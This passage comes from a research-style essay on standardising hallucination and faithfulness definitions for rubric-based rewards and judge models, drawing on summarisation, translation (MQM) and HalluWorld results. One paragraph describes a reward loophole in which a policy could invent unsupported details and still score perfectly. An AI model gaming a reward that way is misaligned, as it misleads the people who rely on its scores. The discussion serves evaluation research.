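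Xu and colleagues tested whether a shared taxonomy makes a judge prompt more general. They described their five error types in a prompt and had GPT-3.5 look for each type in summaries from ten datasets. The table compares this prompt with one that asks for a direct verdict and one that asks for reasoning first. For reports and stories, where the human labels are scores, the numbers are correlations multiplied by 100. The other rows give balanced accuracy.

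| Kind of summary | Direct verdict | Reasoning first | Error taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM news | 60.0 | 56.2 | 69.0 |
| XSum news | 69.4 | 66.2 | 72.2 |
| Dialogues | 66.9 | 61.6 | 62.8 |
| Official reports | 41.4 | 40.7 | 40.5 |
| Stories | 44.6 | 42.6 | 45.9 |
| Average | 56.5 | 53.5 | 58.1 |

The taxonomy raised the average by 1.6 points over the direct prompt, but the whole gain came from CNN/DM. The average of the other four rows fell slightly, from 55.6 to 55.4. The prompt with reasoning may be the fairer baseline, since the taxonomy prompt also includes an instruction to reason. Against that baseline, the taxonomy helped on every kind of summary except official reports.

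Other parts of the operational definition mattered at least as much. When Xu and colleagues had the judge read each summary in windows of about 30 words, the correlation on official reports rose from 40.5 to 48.4. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o raised accuracy on dialogues from 62.8% to 74.6%. Two developers who shared only the taxonomy could therefore have very different rewards.

### A shared error scheme in translation

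Translation researchers already have a widely used error scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Annotators mark each faulty passage and give it a category, such as mistranslation or omission, and a severity, rather than rating the translation as a whole. According to the guidelines in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), a fixed formula calculates the score from the marked errors. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) gives the weights for an annual translation competition, where lower totals are better: 25 points for text that isn't a translation, 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for minor punctuation.

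The competition's annotators produced these labels to evaluate systems. *Learning from others' mistakes* uses them to fine-tune translation models, so a model can learn from errors that professional translators found in other systems' output. Such reuse depends on a common annotation format.

MQM can also provide a reward for reinforcement learning. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) uses xCOMET to predict where a translation has errors and how severe they are. Every word in a faulty passage receives a reward weighted by the severity of the error. Training with these word-level rewards produced better translations than training with one score per sentence, according to both automatic metrics and human evaluation.

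However, Ramos and colleagues had to change the standard MQM weights, which they found unsuitable for training. Assigning the weight to every word also changes what the score measures. Suppose one translation has six minor errors of one word each, and another has one major error covering two words.

| Scoring | Six minor errors | One major error | Better translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MQM, one penalty per error | 6 | 5 | The one with the major error |
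| Same weights, one penalty per word | 6 | 10 | The one with minor errors |

The two methods use identical categories, severities and weights but rank the translations in opposite orders. MQM is also less universal than its use in competitions might suggest. Belz and colleagues left translation error types out of QCET because the schemes in different papers varied too widely in detail and meaning.

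### Reward models that accept any rubric

Some reward models take the rubric as input, so a developer can supply new criteria without retraining the model. This removes the need for everyone to use the same rubric, but only if the model follows the one it is given. Of the three judges that Hu and colleagues tested, Prometheus, an early model of this type, was the worst at distinguishing between criteria.

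Such a model may also have learned a fixed meaning for a familiar term. If most of its training examples treated every unsupported detail as a hallucination, it might keep doing so when a new rubric allows true additions. To check, a developer can have the model grade "Canberra, which was founded in 1913" against the reference "Canberra" under two rubrics, one that forbids unsupported details and one that forbids only false ones. If the model gives the same verdict both times, it is misapplying at least one rubric. The check needs several examples because a model could pass one by chance.

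### Whether behaviour transfers

If two rewards gave identical advantages to every possible response, training on either would produce the same policy, apart from random variation. But developers can compare rewards only on a sample of responses, which may not include the kinds that become common during training. The third premise also depends on behaviour learned in one setting carrying over to others.

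*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition of hallucination to models' answers about gridworlds (simple maps with rooms, doors and objects), chess positions and Linux terminal logs. Since a program records the state of each world, nobody has to label the answers by hand. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the terminal questions and judged which of them had a clear answer.

The table's first three columns of figures give overall hallucination rates. The last two cover only questions where the correct response is to say that the available information isn't enough.

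| Model | Gridworld | Chess | Terminal | Unanswerable, gridworld | Unanswerable, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% | 3.4% | 39.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% | 1.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% | 0.5% | 47.1% |
| GLM-5 | 14.3% | 56.9% | 26.3% | 0.0% | 33.7% |

GPT-4o almost never gave a definite answer to an unanswerable question in a gridworld, but did so nearly half the time in the terminal. The terminal logs are much longer and messier, which could explain why most models did worse there. But difficulty alone can't explain why the models' ranking changed. Kimi K2.6 gave such answers less often than GPT-4o and GLM-5 in gridworlds and chess, but more often than any other model in the terminal.

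The definition also varies somewhat. The formula in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* counts only false claims as hallucinations. HalluWorld, a benchmark based on that definition, adds a rule about overclaiming. It also counts a definite answer to an unanswerable question, even though such a guess might be true.

HalluWorld shows that a low hallucination rate in one setting doesn't guarantee a low rate in another under almost the same definition. It tests existing models and doesn't train any, so it can't show how far a learned behaviour would spread. But a policy that learned to admit ignorance in short, tidy prompts might still guess when it has to search a long log.

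The translation experiment offers some support for transfer. Ramos and colleagues evaluated their models with human evaluation and six automatic metrics, of which only xCOMET had supplied the reward. Two of the other metrics belong to the same COMET family, so they may share some of xCOMET's errors. The experiment also compared word-level with sentence-level rewards, not a shared definition with a private one, so it doesn't show that standardisation caused the improvement.

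Different rewards can produce similar behaviour. When Luo, Peng and colleagues compared a reward for supported claims with one that penalised contradictions, average scores were almost the same on all four models. A rubric can also fail to give the same benefit when it is reused unchanged. For example, MetaRubric's final rubric helped little in a new run.

### Objections to a single definition

Liu and colleagues argue that a common definition has practical value even though summarisation, question answering and computer-using agents need different references, because a common structure helps predict which remedies will work where. For example, retrieving documents helps when the reference world consists of facts in documents, but does little when the reference world is the state of a running program. The structure would also explain why a model could improve on a summarisation test and get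 worse on a test of factual accuracy.

This is a good defence of a shared vocabulary, but it leaves little case for a shared reward. If a summariser and a trivia bot have different reference worlds, their rewards will still score true additions differently. Liu and colleagues accept that open-ended questions have no complete reference world, and suggest using a limited, versioned one, such as a Wikipedia snapshot. Rewards based on different snapshots could then score a claim about a recent event differently, but at least the reason would be clear.

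Standardisation could also spread a flawed definition. If all developers and benchmarks counted a response as faithful whenever it contradicted nothing in the source, a policy that invented details on points the source doesn't cover would get a perfect score in training and on every test. A benchmark with a stricter rule would expose the problem. Binary RAR had this loophole. The policy didn't exploit it, but we know that only because the test used a stricter definition.

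A shared definition would make a known flaw easier to correct, since one revision could fix many rewards. However, the flaw is harder to notice if every test uses the same definition. Developers who adopt a standard criterion for training would therefore benefit from keeping at least one evaluation that defines the quality differently.

Finally, judges can interpret the same text differently, as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 did with the short faithfulness prompt. Standard wording alone would not fix this, so a standard should also include borderline responses, each with its intended verdict. Developers could then check whether a new judge applies the definition as its authors meant it.

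### Declaring a definition without unifying it

A weaker proposal is to let every team keep its own definition but require it to declare the choices behind it. Shimorina and Belz (2021), in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, provide a form for this, which covers experiments where people evaluate computer-generated text. For each criterion, the form asks for:

- the name, definition and question, exactly as the evaluators saw them
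- whether evaluators compared the output with its input, with something external or with nothing
- the rating scale and the method for combining individual ratings
- the agreement between evaluators, if anyone measured it

The form covers human evaluators, so it has no entry for a judge model. It also has no separate entry for unmentioned details or hedged errors, which appear only if the written definition happens to address them. A version for rubric rewards would need these additions. For the question about Australia's capital, the declaration for "no hallucination" might look like this:

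| Entry | Declared choice |
|---|---|
| Reference | The reference answer, then a web search |
| If they conflict | The web search wins |
| Unit | Each claim in the response |
| Details missing from the reference | Acceptable if the search confirms them |
| Details that nobody can confirm | Acceptable unless specific |
| Threshold | One fault fails the response |
| Hedged errors | Count as faults |
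| Abstentions | Pass |
| Judge | Model, version and full prompt |
| Test cases | "Canberra, which was founded in 1913" passes; "It may be Sydney" fails |

Without adopting the same definition, a second team could tell from this table that the reward won't discourage true additions. It could also tell that abstentions pass, so the rubric needs another criterion that rewards answering the question.

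But a declaration can be wrong. Confident AI's descriptions of its faithfulness metric differ on whether the text must support a claim or merely not contradict it. Belz and colleagues give priority to the question evaluators actually answered. For a reward, the equivalent is the judge's full prompt and its verdicts on the test cases. A team that reuses the reward should rerun those cases with its own judge and add some from its own task, since a judge that works on short trivia answers may fail on long reports.

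Declarations also take time to write, and HealthBench alone has about 48,000 criteria. Most of those concern a single conversation and leave little to interpret, so they don't each need a declaration. One declaration could cover the judge's general instructions, and others could cover broad criteria such as "no hallucination" or "claims are supported by citations", which developers are most likely to copy from one rubric to another.
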